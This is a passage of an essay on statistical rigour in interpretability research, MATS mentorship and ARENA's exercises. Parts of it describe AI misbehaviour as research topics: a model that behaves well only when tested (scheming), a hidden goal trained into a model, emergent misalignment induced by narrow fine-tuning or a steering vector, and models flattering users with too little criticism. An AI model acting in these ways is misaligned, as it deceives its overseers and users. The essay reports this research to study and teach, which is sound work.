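Paul Bogdan, a postdoctoral researcher in psychology and neuroscience, was a MATS scholar with Nanda in the summer of 2025. His post *Statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond* (2025) applies lessons from psychology's failed replications to interpretability.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. Many researchers accept anything below .05, but Bogdan thinks they shouldn't settle even for .02. In psychology, 74% of replication attempts succeeded when the original p-value was .005 or less, compared with 28% when it was between .005 and .05. A well-designed study of a real effect usually produces a very small p-value. Among studies with an 80% chance of getting below .05, only about a quarter of the significant results should fall between .01 and .05.

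Suppose blind raters compare GPT-2's writing under the happiness vector with its writing under a random vector, on 40 prompts. If they rate the happiness-vector text more cheerful on 27 prompts, a standard two-sided test gives p = .04. If they do so on 31, p is about .0007. A student with the weaker result can write another hundred prompts in a few minutes, so Bogdan advises people in this field to collect more data and aim for p < .001. Nanda recommends the same threshold for exploratory work because the number of possible hypotheses is so large.

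Bogdan also says it is fine to test again after every new data point, as long as the threshold is strict. By his figures, someone who does this up to 100 times will get a false positive about 12% of the time with a threshold of .05, and about 5% of the time with .01. These figures look too low, since the standard tables for repeated testing give about 37% and 10%. His stricter target of .001 would still be adequate.

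The mistake Bogdan considers most dangerous is treating related measurements as independent. He had a small reasoning model answer 50 exam questions and saved its layer 10 activations for every token, more than 10,000 in total. He then trained a classifier to tell which of the 50 answers a token came from. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time, but the classifier was right over 90% of the time. This was so high that he suspected an error, but a different kind of classifier was still right 65% of the time.

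This is a problem for probes trained on individual tokens. Suppose a student wants to know whether a model can detect that its answer will be wrong, and trains a probe on tokens from right and wrong answers. If the student splits the tokens at random into a training set and a test set, both sets will contain tokens from the same answers. The probe can then learn to identify each answer and match it to its label, without detecting any uncertainty. The student can avoid this by keeping all the tokens from one answer in the same set, or by using one data point per answer. In the happiness example, 40 continuations of 100 tokens each count as 40 observations rather than 4,000.

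For complicated analyses, Bogdan recommends a permutation test, which involves shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole analysis more than a hundred times to see what results chance alone produces. If a fifth of the shuffled runs do as well as the real one, the p-value is .20.

A permutation test shows only that a probe beats chance, and a probe can beat chance on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2026) takes its name from a brain-scanning study of a dead salmon, where the standard analysis of the time reported regions that predicted social emotions. The paper gives a language-model equivalent, in which a simple probe on a BERT with random weights could tell positive film-review sentences from negative ones better than chance. That probe would pass a permutation test, so the student also needs the random-weights control.

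If a rough correction for a confound (an outside factor that could explain a result) shrinks an effect by a third or a half, Bogdan suspects that a better correction would remove the effect completely. A student who partly corrects for the length of the happy prompts and loses half of the effect shouldn't conclude that the other half is real.

### Rewriting a sweeping claim

A student might sum up the happiness project as follows: "We have found the direction that language models use to represent happiness, and it controls their mood." With invented results, a version that keeps to the evidence could read:

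"The smallest GPT-2 was tested on 40 new prompts about everyday events, with exclamation marks blocked. On 31 of them, blind raters found the writing more cheerful when a direction computed from 32 happy and 32 sad prompts was added at layer 6 than when a random direction of the same length was added. Opening the prompt with a cheerful sentence worked better than adding the computed direction."

| Sweeping wording | Narrow wording | Evidence for the narrow wording | What the sweeping wording would need |
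|---|---|---|---|
| "language models" | "the smallest GPT-2" | Experiments on that model | Other sizes, and models from other companies |
| "the direction" | "a direction computed from 32 happy and 32 sad prompts" | Published prompts and code | A search for other directions with the same effect |
| "use to represent" | "adding a direction … at layer 6" | A steering experiment | Removing the direction while GPT-2 reads ordinary happy text, and finding that its predictions get worse |
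| "happiness" | "more cheerful, according to blind raters and with exclamation marks blocked" | Raters who don't know which text is which, and a test that rules out punctuation | Tests that also rule out subject matter, emphasis and politeness |
| "controls" | "than adding a random direction … on 31 of 40 new prompts" | A random control with its strength tuned in the same way, and prompts that played no part in the tuning | A reliable effect on many kinds of text |
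| No mention of alternatives | "Opening the prompt with a cheerful sentence worked better" | The same test with a cheerful opening and no vector | A vector that beats the cheerful opening |

"Mood" has no row because none of these experiments bears on whether GPT-2 has one.

If one of the experiments fails, the student can change the clause it tested and keep the rest of the claim. For example, if the effect disappears when the student blocks exclamation marks, the claim becomes that the direction makes GPT-2 punctuate more excitedly, which is less interesting but may well be true.

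The narrow version is also long and dull, and Nanda accepts that the key sentence of an abstract has to lose some nuance. He says that many people read a paper's title, fewer read the abstract, and hardly any read the rest, so most people see only the sentences with the least room for qualifications. The qualifications are meant to go in the limitations section. Nanda wants researchers to write it with likely misunderstandings in mind, because they know the weaknesses of their work better than any reader. He isn't sure whether such a section makes a paper easier or harder to publish. He recommends that people who need publications do the best science they can for most of the project and make the paper conference-friendly only at the end. They can undo any harm this does in the version they put online.

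### Prompting as a competitor

The narrow claim ends with a comparison to a baseline. Nanda often sees papers that show a new technique gets decent results, but not that it beats what people would otherwise use. Such results support the claim that the technique works at all, not that anyone should use it. In his guide, he says that people who want others to adopt a steering vector need to show that it beats changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. He also warns that researchers naturally put more effort into their new method than into the baseline, so he tells them to tune the baseline just as carefully.

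In early 2025, several groups made such comparisons for SAEs. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested about a dozen methods on two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They studied two layers in each model and took 500 concepts for each layer from a public list of SAE labels. To train the methods that learn from examples, they had a stronger language model write responses containing each concept.

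In the steering test, the Gemma models received ten ordinary instructions per concept, and each method tried to work the concept into the answers. A language model gave every answer a mark of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and being fluent (*f*). The overall score was

3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A vector that makes a model write "bridge bridge bridge" therefore scores zero, even though the output includes the concept. For the steering vectors, the researchers tried 14 strengths on half of the instructions and reported the best one's score on the other half.

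In the detection test, each method had to distinguish texts with the concept from texts without it. The researchers measured this by AUROC, the chance that a method scores a random text with the concept above a random text without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
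| ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu and colleagues | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE direction with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE direction chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

Prompting steered far better than any vector. The difference between averages, which the student used to compute the happiness vector, beat the SAEs at both tasks. The researchers designed both the benchmark and one of the methods it tested, which is a reason for some caution, but they reported that plain prompting beat their own method.

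The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. Using labelled examples to choose an SAE direction raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. A student who has shown that a direction detects happiness therefore can't assume it will also produce happy text, and needs a separate experiment for each claim.

The paper's subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", is broader than the test behind it. A language model wrote the labels for the SAE directions, often about particular words, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that bad labels explain at least part of the poor performance. If a direction's label is wrong, steering with that direction will fail even if the SAE has found a good concept.

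Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this explanation. They labelled SAE directions using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". They looked for directions active mainly on posts with a given tag, kept the best-matching pairs, and steered Gemma-2-9B with them. On several forums the SAE directions scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still lower than prompting.

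Jørgensen and Hansen's result supports the narrower claim that well-labelled SAE directions steer much better than AxBench suggested. The comparison with LoRA is weaker, because they took LoRA's score from the AxBench paper, which used different concepts. Prompting did better on the new labels than on the old ones, possibly because the new ones were simpler, and LoRA might have done better on them too. They also describe picking a separate strength for each direction as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues had already picked one for each concept, so separate strengths probably don't explain the improvement.

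One objection is that prompting is a somewhat unfair baseline, since companies train these models to follow prompts. But a student who recommends the happiness vector as a way to get cheerful text still has to show that it works better than prompting. A student who claims only that the vector affects tone needs to compare it with a random vector instead.

### Probes that didn't need an SAE

Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, including Nanda, compared SAEs with ordinary methods for training probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They tested conditions where SAEs seemed likely to help: very few examples, very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. If an SAE has already sorted activations into concepts, a probe should need less data to find the right concept.

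SAE probes did best on some datasets, but with enough datasets any method will do best on some by luck. A paper that showed only those datasets would have looked encouraging. The researchers therefore imitated someone who picks whichever of several methods does best on a validation set. Adding SAE probes to those methods did not reliably improve the results. SAEs also looked promising for other tasks, such as spotting badly labelled datasets, until the researchers found simple methods that did about as well.

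In March 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that its own prediction about SAE probes had failed in tests on harmful requests. Ordinary linear probes detected these requests almost perfectly, even when they tried to trick the model in ways unlike anything in the training data. Probes that used a handful of SAE directions could fit the training data but did worse on those unfamiliar attempts. The team had trained and released many of the SAEs that other researchers relied on, so it had little reason to want this outcome.

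Later that year, Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called a really simple and really boring technique that works. In his guide, he writes that he finds it a little embarrassing that the interpretability method with a clear use in monitoring the most advanced models is about a decade old.

### Removing one part at a time

Besides comparing a method with a baseline to see whether it is worth using, researchers can run ablations to find which parts of it contribute to the result. If they make changes A, B and C to a standard method and test only all three together, they can't tell which ones mattered. Nanda advises removing one change at a time and measuring the effect. This can miss redundant parts, as activation patching can, so testing each change on its own is also worthwhile.

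The guide's example is a method for making a language model forget dangerous knowledge. According to Nanda, the original method in the RMU paper was supposed to depend on a meaningful steering vector, but follow-up work found that it added a vector large enough to break the model and that a random vector worked just as well.

In 2024 Nathaniel Li and colleagues published a set of test questions about knowledge useful for making weapons, together with an unlearning method. In the first version of the paper, the method was called CUT and used a vector computed by comparing the model's activations on prompts about being a novice with those on prompts about being an expert. A revised version replaced CUT with RMU, which trains the model so that dangerous text pushes its activations towards *c × u*, where *u* is a random direction and *c* is a large number. RMU also trains the model to keep its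 activations on harmless text close to what they were before.

RMU therefore uses a random vector by design, and CUT was the method with the supposedly meaningful vector. Li and colleagues made the change in their own paper, so outsiders played less of a role in exposing the mistake than the guide implies. Nanda's lesson still holds. Replacing the vector with a random one takes a line or two of code, and anyone who had tried it on CUT would have learned that the contrast between novice and expert was not what made the method work.

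### Practical tasks and the case for full understanding

These comparisons help explain why DeepMind's team came to favour proxy tasks by the end of the year. Linear probes can be tested on a practical task but not on the team's earlier measure, the accuracy of the rebuilt activations, which applies only to SAEs and similar methods. Better scores on that measure could therefore never have shown that a linear probe would do a job as well or better.

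Relatedly, Nanda argues in his guide that if interpretability lets researchers do something they couldn't do without it, they have probably learned something real, and that this is hard to fake. One of his favourite examples is a contest in which teams searched for a hidden goal that Anthropic researchers had trained into a model. Teams that used the model's internals came first and third, and a team that didn't came second. Nanda calls the outcome a bit ambiguous. With so few teams, differences in skill could explain the order, but the contest's design made it possible for a team without interpretability to win.

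By then Nanda had also given up on reverse-engineering a whole model. He thinks models contain some understandable high-level structure and a very long tail of niche heuristics. Researchers can ignore the tail for most practical purposes, but not if they want guarantees or want to claim they understand most of the model.

Other researchers still want the full explanation. Leo Gao of OpenAI argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, that understanding the mechanism is most valuable when behaviour can't show what researchers need to know, such as whether a model is scheming. A model that behaves well because it is being tested could get the same score on every practical task as one that is simply well behaved. Nanda's team would agree that this is a serious problem, but it hopes to make progress on it without explaining everything else in the model.

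Another reply is that careful qualitative work can be more rigorous than a badly chosen score. An essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish much of their work, accepts that mature fields are right to rely on summary statistics, because they have learned which ones to use and how each can mislead. But it argues that a young field hasn't learned this, so a number may not measure what people think it does, or may hide the complexity they set out to study.

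Qualitative work can also go badly wrong. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the 6502, an old computer chip that engineers understand completely. The analyses produced plausible results that missed how the chip works, and Jonas and Kording could tell because they already knew the correct answer. Researchers who study a language model usually have no known answer to check against, so they need some outside test, and the disagreement is largely about whether a practical task is a good enough one.

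AxBench shows how such a task can reward the wrong thing. A method that only counts words scored 0.914 at detecting concepts, close to the best methods, partly because a language model had written the texts containing the concepts and left statistical traces that word counts could pick up. A method could therefore score well without revealing anything about Gemma's internals. The steering test has a different weakness, because it rewards a method for getting a model to mention baseball while answering an unrelated question, and an instruction to mention baseball does that very well. A student who wants to know what the happiness direction stands for would learn more by blocking exclamation marks than by checking the direction's rank on such a test.

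## How MATS mentors select and supervise, 2022 to 2026

Both practical tasks and experienced mentors can provide an outside check on a beginner's results. Most readers of Neel Nanda's guides never get an experienced mentor, but the few who join his stream at MATS do. A stream is a mentor or group of mentors with their own projects and fellows. Nanda chooses his fellows partly by how well they doubt their own results. In the winter of 2023 to 2024, his candidates took a month-long remote course that ended in a research sprint, which MATS says informed his choice. By August 2025, he had added a long written task before the course.

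### The application task

Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. They then sent him a write-up and an executive summary, for which they could take up to two extra hours. General learning beforehand didn't count towards the limit.

Applicants could use AI tools for all of this. Nanda strongly recommended them because he wanted to see how people would really work, but he said he would reject anything that read like "LLM slop". The rest of the programme has a stricter rule. On its page for the Summer 2026 cohort, MATS forbids applicants to use a language model to write any part of an application unless a particular test allows it.

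Nanda ideally wants to learn something new from an application. The applicant identifies a hypothesis, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains that evidence clearly. Nanda tells people that a well-analysed negative result is better than a weak positive one. For example, an applicant who finds that a "happiness vector" in GPT-2 actually tracks exclamation marks does better to report that than to claim the vector represents the model's mood.

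An older version of his criteria, on MATS's *AI Interpretability* page, lists scepticism among the core skills. He much prefers a small, rigorous claim to a fascinating but overconfident one, and suggests that applicants show scepticism by discussing alternative hypotheses and the limits of their evidence.

Anyone who knows what Nanda wants can add a paragraph of doubts to any result, and an AI tool can write a plausible one in seconds. A doubt that led to an experiment, like the one about exclamation marks, is harder to fake. The same criteria also allow applicants to try many things and interpret the results afterwards, which suits a short exploratory project as long as they say how many things they tried.

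Applicants can also choose a project about whether interpretability results can be trusted. Nanda's suggestions in *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About* included checking whether the assumptions behind SAEs hold in real language models, and working out how to tell whether one has found the "true" direction for a concept.

### A successful application

One applicant who succeeded in December 2025 later published the whole submission, including a log of the hours spent, as *My Neel Nanda MATS 10.0 Application*. The project asked which training documents cause a known problem with SAEs, where a direction that stands for one concept in a small SAE may split into several narrower ones in a larger SAE. The applicant used influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if a given document had counted for more in training.

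For each of 20 directions, the applicant listed the 200 documents, out of 10,000, with the most estimated influence on the direction and the 200 that activated it most strongly. They then divided the number of documents on both lists by the number on at least one. This score averaged 0.468, or about 128 shared documents. The score expected by chance is about 0.01, not the 0.02 the applicant reported, because two random lists of this size would share only about four documents.

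The applicant told readers to be very sceptical of this result, even though it was far above chance. They had measured influence by which documents would raise a direction's activation on its own top-activating examples, and had then compared those documents with a list of top-activating examples, so some overlap was inevitable.

In the next experiment, the applicant avoided this circularity by identifying which documents push a pair of directions closer together and which pull them apart. They studied 25 pairs that looked like split concepts, with 25 random pairs as a baseline. They expected both directions in a pair to activate on the same words in the documents that pushed them together. A few examples fitted this hypothesis, but the applicant found no evidence for it when they tested it.

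They reported this in the body of the write-up, but in the executive summary they described the examples that fitted, left out the failed test, and wrote that the experiments gave evidence that specific documents drive splitting. Anyone who read only the summary would have got the more exciting version. Nanda accepted the application anyway, perhaps for its technical ambition or perhaps for the doubts in the body.

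The log shows how little time was left for checking. After 16 hours, the applicant guessed they had done about five hours of actual research, because making two software packages work together had taken so long. Earlier they had lost time on a question that turned out not to interest them, which they put down to stress. They thought the project had been far too complicated, and wished they had spent two hours on each of four ideas, continued with the most promising one, and left more time for writing.

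### From 32 people to eight

About 32 applicants go on to a paid, five-week online exploration phase. For the first three weeks they work part-time, reading, attending talks and collaborating on projects that last a few days. They spend the last two weeks full-time on a research sprint in pairs. Nanda then picks about eight people, largely based on their sprints, for a 12-week in-person research phase in which each pair writes a paper.

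The numbers and lengths were the same in the following round, which Ha (2025) announced for MATS in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*

| | Call of August 2025 | Call of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications due | 29 August 2025 | 23 December 2025 |
| Exploration phase, about 32 people | 29 September to 31 October 2025 | 2 February to 6 March 2026 |
| Research phase, about 8 people | 5 January to 27 March 2026 | 1 June to 21 August 2026 |

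Nanda has since opened applications for MATS 12.0. His stream has moved away from studying a model's internals for their own sake. MATS now describes it as using whatever method suits the problem, including reading and editing the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

Someone who reaches the exploration phase has roughly a one in four chance of getting a place. Nanda warns that some people find this very stressful, although participants are generally cooperative. A pair whose hypothesis fails after a week has only one week left to find something else to show him, so pairs have a strong reason not to look too hard for flaws. Working in pairs helps because a partner may spot a bug, but the partner also wants a place and so has the same reason not to look too hard.

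Of the sprint participants Nanda didn't take in the summer 2025 cohort, he helped between eight and ten turn their sprints into papers, and five found other mentors. Arthur Conmy, a former scholar of Nanda's who now works on his team at Google DeepMind, runs his own MATS stream and interviews sprint participants whom Nanda doesn't take.

### Selection in the rest of MATS

Other applicants go through a central process, which now includes a test of something close to scepticism. *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience*, by an applicant for autumn 2026, describes a research-taste test of about an hour and a half on a fictional AI scenario. Candidates had to come up with hypotheses and decide which follow-up experiments mattered most. The applicant thought the aim was to see whether candidates could reason well without becoming overconfident or fixing on irrelevant details. Of the nine streams the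 applicant applied to, only the one run by OpenAI's safety team accepted them.

MATS's selection process is very noisy. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and MATS made about 120 offers, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of several cohorts. Across three earlier cohorts, application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of the people they had supervised. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who would get in but had almost no correlation with those ratings. That correlation understates how useful the test was, because only people who got in were rated, and most low scorers did not get in.

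The ratings can't show whether mentors reward doubt either. Mentors scored fellows on four qualities, but a single overall impression accounted for 60 to 70% of the variation. *MATS fellow selection* attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor who thinks well of a fellow rates them higher on everything. The scores would look much the same whether mentors rated fellows higher or lower for finding flaws in their own results.

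Nanda's process runs alongside the central one, and they sometimes reach different results. *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, from the same analysis, includes 14 of his trainees who had failed the central filter. Eight of them (57%) were wanted by at least one stream. That fits his claim that a work task finds people whose CVs would not get them in. But most of the eight came through his own process, so this result mainly shows that he stood by his earlier judgement. No ratings of their work existed yet.

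### What the mentor does about doubt

Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, or 18 hours over the 12-week research phase. MATS expects fellows to work 40 hours a week, so the pair does about 960 hours of work in that time, and he can't check much of it himself. He says his main role is to lend scholars his research taste, which takes very little of his time, while they develop their own.

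In one meeting, for example, a mentor could question the overlap result from the successful application. The mentor might first propose another explanation, such as that influence functions merely find documents containing the same words as the top-activating examples. To separate the two explanations, the student could rank all 10,000 documents by how many words they share with those examples, without using influence functions. If this list overlaps with the top-activating documents just as well, influence functions have added nothing.

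The mentor also has to judge when the evidence is strong enough. If influence functions did clearly better than counting shared words, 20 directions might be enough to justify another week's work but too few for a paper. If they did no better, the mentor would probably press the student to change course, which is hard for a student to decide alone after spending ten hours getting the software to work. MATS's definition of research taste includes knowing when to stop or change a line of research.

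Scholars have told Nanda that he is good at red-teaming and generating ideas, but that he can be blunt and expects them to work independently. In July 2025 he told Wiblin that the most famous PhD supervisors are often the worst, because they are too busy or because being good at research doesn't make them patient.

Other interpretability mentors at MATS have worked differently. Lee Sharkey, then at Apollo Research, offered an hour a week with light guidance and saved his most detailed feedback for work about to go public. Conmy would rather discuss experiments than theory, and his stream measures new techniques against baselines. MATS reports that in 2024 Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR AI had scholars build a benchmark of circuits whose workings are known in advance, so that researchers could test whether their methods recover the right answer.

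Between meetings, a student can ask a language model for criticism, but models tend to criticise the user too little. Nanda told Wiblin that he gets round this by telling the model that a friend wrote the text and will be sad if the feedback isn't brutally honest. A model asked to be brutal will also find fault with sound work, so the student could try the same prompt on a result known to be solid and see whether the objections are weaker.

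### Ethan Perez on speed

Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, supervises MATS fellows in a large shared stream with colleagues from several organisations. Perez (2024), in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, gives rough weights to the qualities he looks for in collaborators:

| Quality | Weight |
|---|---|
| Implementing ideas quickly | 45% |
| Getting things to work | 25% |
| Choosing the direction of the project | 20% |
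| Communicating clearly | 5% |
| Other, such as being a good teammate | 5% |

Someone who does very well at the first of these can discuss an idea one day and report the next day whether it worked. Perez wants so many results that a weekly one-hour meeting feels too short to discuss them. For most projects, he recommends sending a model 10 to 100 messages by hand before writing any serious code, and keeping experiments under about 16 hours so they can run overnight.

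Perez gives scepticism no separate weight. Under "getting things to work", he asks people to diagnose and fix what isn't working, but he doesn't ask for the same diagnosis when something does work. If researchers look for bugs only after disappointing results, they will fix the bugs that worsen their method's results and leave in those that inflate them.

Perez explicitly excludes interpretability from these criteria. Speed is safer in the research he has in mind, such as making a model resist harmful requests. A researcher can try twenty methods, and if the last one works on new requests, the nineteen failures don't matter. There is no such test for an explanation of what a direction in a model's activations represents, so a researcher who tries twenty explanations may settle on one that fits only by chance.

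Even in Perez's field, researchers need to retest whichever version of a method performs best. Perez advises against using fewer than 300 examples in quick experiments. Suppose a researcher tests twenty versions of a method, each on a different 300 examples, and every version has a true success rate of 50%. The best version will appear to succeed about 55% of the time, on average, by luck. On 300 new examples, it would succeed around 50% of the time.

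Perez recommends checks such as confirming that a classifier choosing between two answers has a loss below −log(0.5), or about 0.69, on new data. A classifier would get a loss of 0.69 by always giving each answer a probability of 50%. He also tells people to treat any experiment they learn from as a win, because rooting for success is less accurate and harder to sustain. He sets aside two to four weeks or more for writing a paper, partly because people discover then that they need further experiments to understand what is going on.

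Nanda and Perez therefore agree on more than the weights suggest. Both want quick experiments early on and are happy to drop a project. Fellows in Perez's stream spend about a week trying out projects before choosing one, much as the applicant with the overcomplicated SAE project wished they had done. But Nanda tells beginners to assume a good result is false, while Perez mostly worries that they will take too long to get one.

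### Predicting the mentor's answers

Perez thinks the main thing to learn from a mentor is a strong mental model of what they would say, including what they would criticise and which experiment they would run next. One way to build this model is to write down predictions before each meeting. A student with a happiness vector might write: "She'll ask whether a random vector does the same. She'll say 40 prompts are enough. She'll tell me to carry on." If the mentor instead asks whether the rating model just gives higher scores to long answers, the student has learned an objection they would have missed and can raise it themselves next time.

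The exercise gives students frequent feedback on judgements that would otherwise take months to test. It also suits Perez's meetings, because he asks students to bring a ranked list of next steps, which is easier for him to correct than to write. But students are learning to predict the mentor's judgement, which may be wrong.

In an early MATS project, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda studied how small networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. In the abstract on MATS's *Summer 2022* page, they report that the networks consistently learn an algorithm based on representation theory, and that ablations confirmed their understanding. This appears to be the toy-model project that Nanda later used as a warning about trusting successful predictions. If so, he made that mistake himself, and a student who had learned to predict his judgments perfectly would have made it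 too.

A student who learns to notice the same flaws as the mentor can become less useful as a check on the mentor. Suppose a mentor notices 80% of the flaws in a set of results and a student independently notices 70%. Together they miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. If the exercise teaches the student to notice exactly what the mentor notices, the student working alone improves from 70% to 80%, but the pair now misses 20%.

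Students can protect themselves by predicting the result of the next experiment and comparing their own guess and the mentor's with what happens. They can also write down the objections the mentor never raised. Asking a second mentor helps too, if that mentor didn't learn from the first.

### Papers, places and references

Nanda says that the typical scholar in his stream publishes at least one paper as joint first author at a top machine learning conference, but he calls publication a bonus and says his priority is helping people do great research. Scholars still have good reasons to want publications. After the winter 2023 to 2024 programme, they told MATS that their publication record was one of the biggest remaining obstacles to a career in AI safety. *MATS fellow selection* identifies publication record as the most consistent signal across cohorts and recommends that reviewers keep looking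 at it. MATS also uses its fellows' papers and citations to advertise itself.

Fellows can apply to continue for another six to twelve months, and MATS decides based on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their work so far. In *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, a former fellow with no first-author papers at top conferences, no PhD and no formal research experience argues that people in that position gain far more from working on their project to earn a good reference than from spending the programme applying for jobs.

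Whether this encourages honesty depends on the mentor. MATS (2025) says that its mentors vary in how much they emphasise outputs or processes. When a mentor admires well-designed tests that disprove a hypothesis, a fellow can gain by presenting one at the weekly meeting. But a fellow whose mentor mainly counts results has a reason to keep quiet about a failed control, and the mentor may never find out, because they see only what the fellow chooses to show.

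Scholars in Nanda's stream have published negative results. Makelov and Lange worked on the patching illusion, and Josh Engels co-wrote the comparison of SAE probes with ordinary ones. Nanda's list of highlights from his scholars' research includes work on fundamental problems with SAEs alongside successes such as finding the direction that makes models refuse requests.

Those negative results were all about methods that many other researchers were using, so the failures were worth a paper. A pair who spend two weeks finding out that their own steering vector tracks exclamation marks have been just as honest, but few conferences would accept a paper about it. Some pairs post short reports of their sprints online even when they don't plan to continue, which takes much less work than a paper and lets the next student avoid the same failed approach.

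## How ARENA came to teach failure as well as technique, 2023 to 2026

Nanda's guide, written mostly for people without a mentor, recommends ARENA's notebooks. ARENA mainly taught people to run experiments in its early years, and in 2026 it added exercises about experiments that go wrong.

### From Redwood's bootcamp to ARENA

Redwood Research, which developed causal scrubbing, also created the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), where people learned mostly by writing code. O'Rourke and McDougall, who ran ARENA's second iteration in the summer of 2023, based its curriculum on MLAB, a deep learning course by Jacob Hilton, and feedback from the first iteration. Participants spent five days on the basics of neural networks, eight on transformers and mechanistic interpretability, seven on reinforcement learning, and four on training large models, then finished with a capstone project.

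O'Rourke and McDougall thought a lack of hands-on engineering experience was severely holding back people starting in AI safety. Participants said their undergraduate courses hadn't covered transformers. ARENA therefore set out to give people at least 240 hours of practice with the tools. Much of its interpretability material came from tutorials Nanda had published.

By its seventh run, in January and February 2026, ARENA had dropped its separate chapter on training large models and had one on evaluations, in which participants built their own benchmark and studied language-model agents. They still worked through structured exercises on most days early in the course.

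### What a correct answer teaches

In a typical ARENA exercise, the student fills in a function from a description of what it should do, then runs a test that comes with the notebook. If the output is right, the student moves on. A student who gets stuck can look at the solution.

For example, students could do an exercise where they write a function that computes the happiness vector by subtracting the average activation on sad prompts from the average on happy ones. The test might use made-up activations with two numbers each: (1, 2) and (3, 4) for the happy prompts, and (0, 1) and (2, 1) for the sad ones. The averages are (2, 3) and (1, 1), so the function should return (1, 2). A student who subtracts in the wrong order gets (−1, −2) and fails the test.

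This test catches a mistake that would ruin every later experiment. But it checks only the arithmetic, so the function would pass even if the student later used it on happy prompts that were all longer than the sad ones.

Replicating a published result has a similar limitation. Suppose half of all first attempts contain a bug that hides the effect, and no experiment shows an effect that isn't there. If a result is 99% likely to be true and a student's replication shows nothing, there is a 98% chance that the effect is real and a bug is hiding it (0.495 / 0.505), so the student should keep debugging until the result appears.

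If the student is testing a new hypothesis with a 10% chance of being true, the same failure leaves about a 5% chance that the effect is real (0.05 / 0.95). A student who keeps debugging until the expected result appears, as the course taught, will usually be looking for a bug that isn't there. Eventually one of their changes may produce the result by accident.

Exercises with known answers still help, because students who make fewer coding mistakes can trust their results more. But students also need practice deciding whether an experiment failed because of a bug in the code or a flaw in the idea.

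### The capstone projects

O'Rourke and McDougall introduced capstones to see whether participants could work on the material without pre-written exercises. One of the 2023 projects studied how a network trained to solve mazes came to pursue the wrong goal. Another looked for "truth directions" in a larger version of GPT-2. The projects far exceeded the organisers' expectations. The organisers planned to judge future projects on depth of understanding, originality, teamwork, clear and replicable results, and engineering. None of these criteria directly rewards participants for trying to disprove their own findings, although replicable results let other people try.

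For the capstone, ARENA now strongly encourages participants to replicate a paper, such as the one on how GPT-2 completes sentences about Mary and John. They can also extend the paper to questions that may have no known answer.

One group in ARENA's fifth run chose emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains that a language model trained on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code, can start to behave badly in many others. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict this effect.

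In *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues reproduced the effect in smaller models and with a different kind of training data, dangerous medical advice. They also tried to undo the damage with a final round of training meant to teach the model that AI is good. A reader objected that they hadn't tried the same thing with general text unrelated to AI. Perhaps further training on any text would have undone the damage.

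That control would have needed only different training texts. An ARENA notebook would normally include the controls a student needs, so the student wouldn't learn to notice when one is missing. By publishing the capstone, the group got criticism that a notebook's tests couldn't have provided.

### A steering experiment that fails

On 27 February 2026, ARENA announced eight new sets of exercises, each with one to two days of work, and planned to add them to the main course on 1 March. Three cover interpretability techniques. The other five form a new chapter called "Alignment Science", on topics such as emergent misalignment, models' reasoning, and AI agents that test other models for bad behaviour.

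In the announcement, ARENA also explained why people should use the notebooks when a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs code) can turn a paper into experiments. It said that the code has been tested, and that the exercises are in a sensible order, explain how each topic fits into the field, and teach scepticism by pointing out ways this kind of work can fail.

The emergent-misalignment set builds mainly on work by Ed Turner and Anna Soligo, two MATS fellows supervised by Nanda. Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained misaligned models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion in earlier work, and 99% of their answers were coherent, up from 67%. These models are much better for teaching because they need less compute and students don't have to wonder whether a strange answer is malicious or just garbled.

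Some of these models differ from the original by a very small change called a rank-1 adapter. For an input *x*, part of the original model computes *Wx*, where *W* is a table of weights. With the adapter it computes

*Wx* + (*u · x*)*v*

where *u* and *v* are lists of numbers learned in training. The adapter therefore adds a direction *v*, much like a steering vector, but with a strength that depends on how well the input matches *u*.

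Steering can also produce emergent misalignment without any further training. In a talk, Soligo (2025) described how to compute a misalignment vector by comparing a model's activations on misaligned and aligned responses. Adding this vector of only 5,120 numbers made a normal model with 14 billion parameters misaligned. Removing the same direction from a misaligned model's activations made it behave well again.

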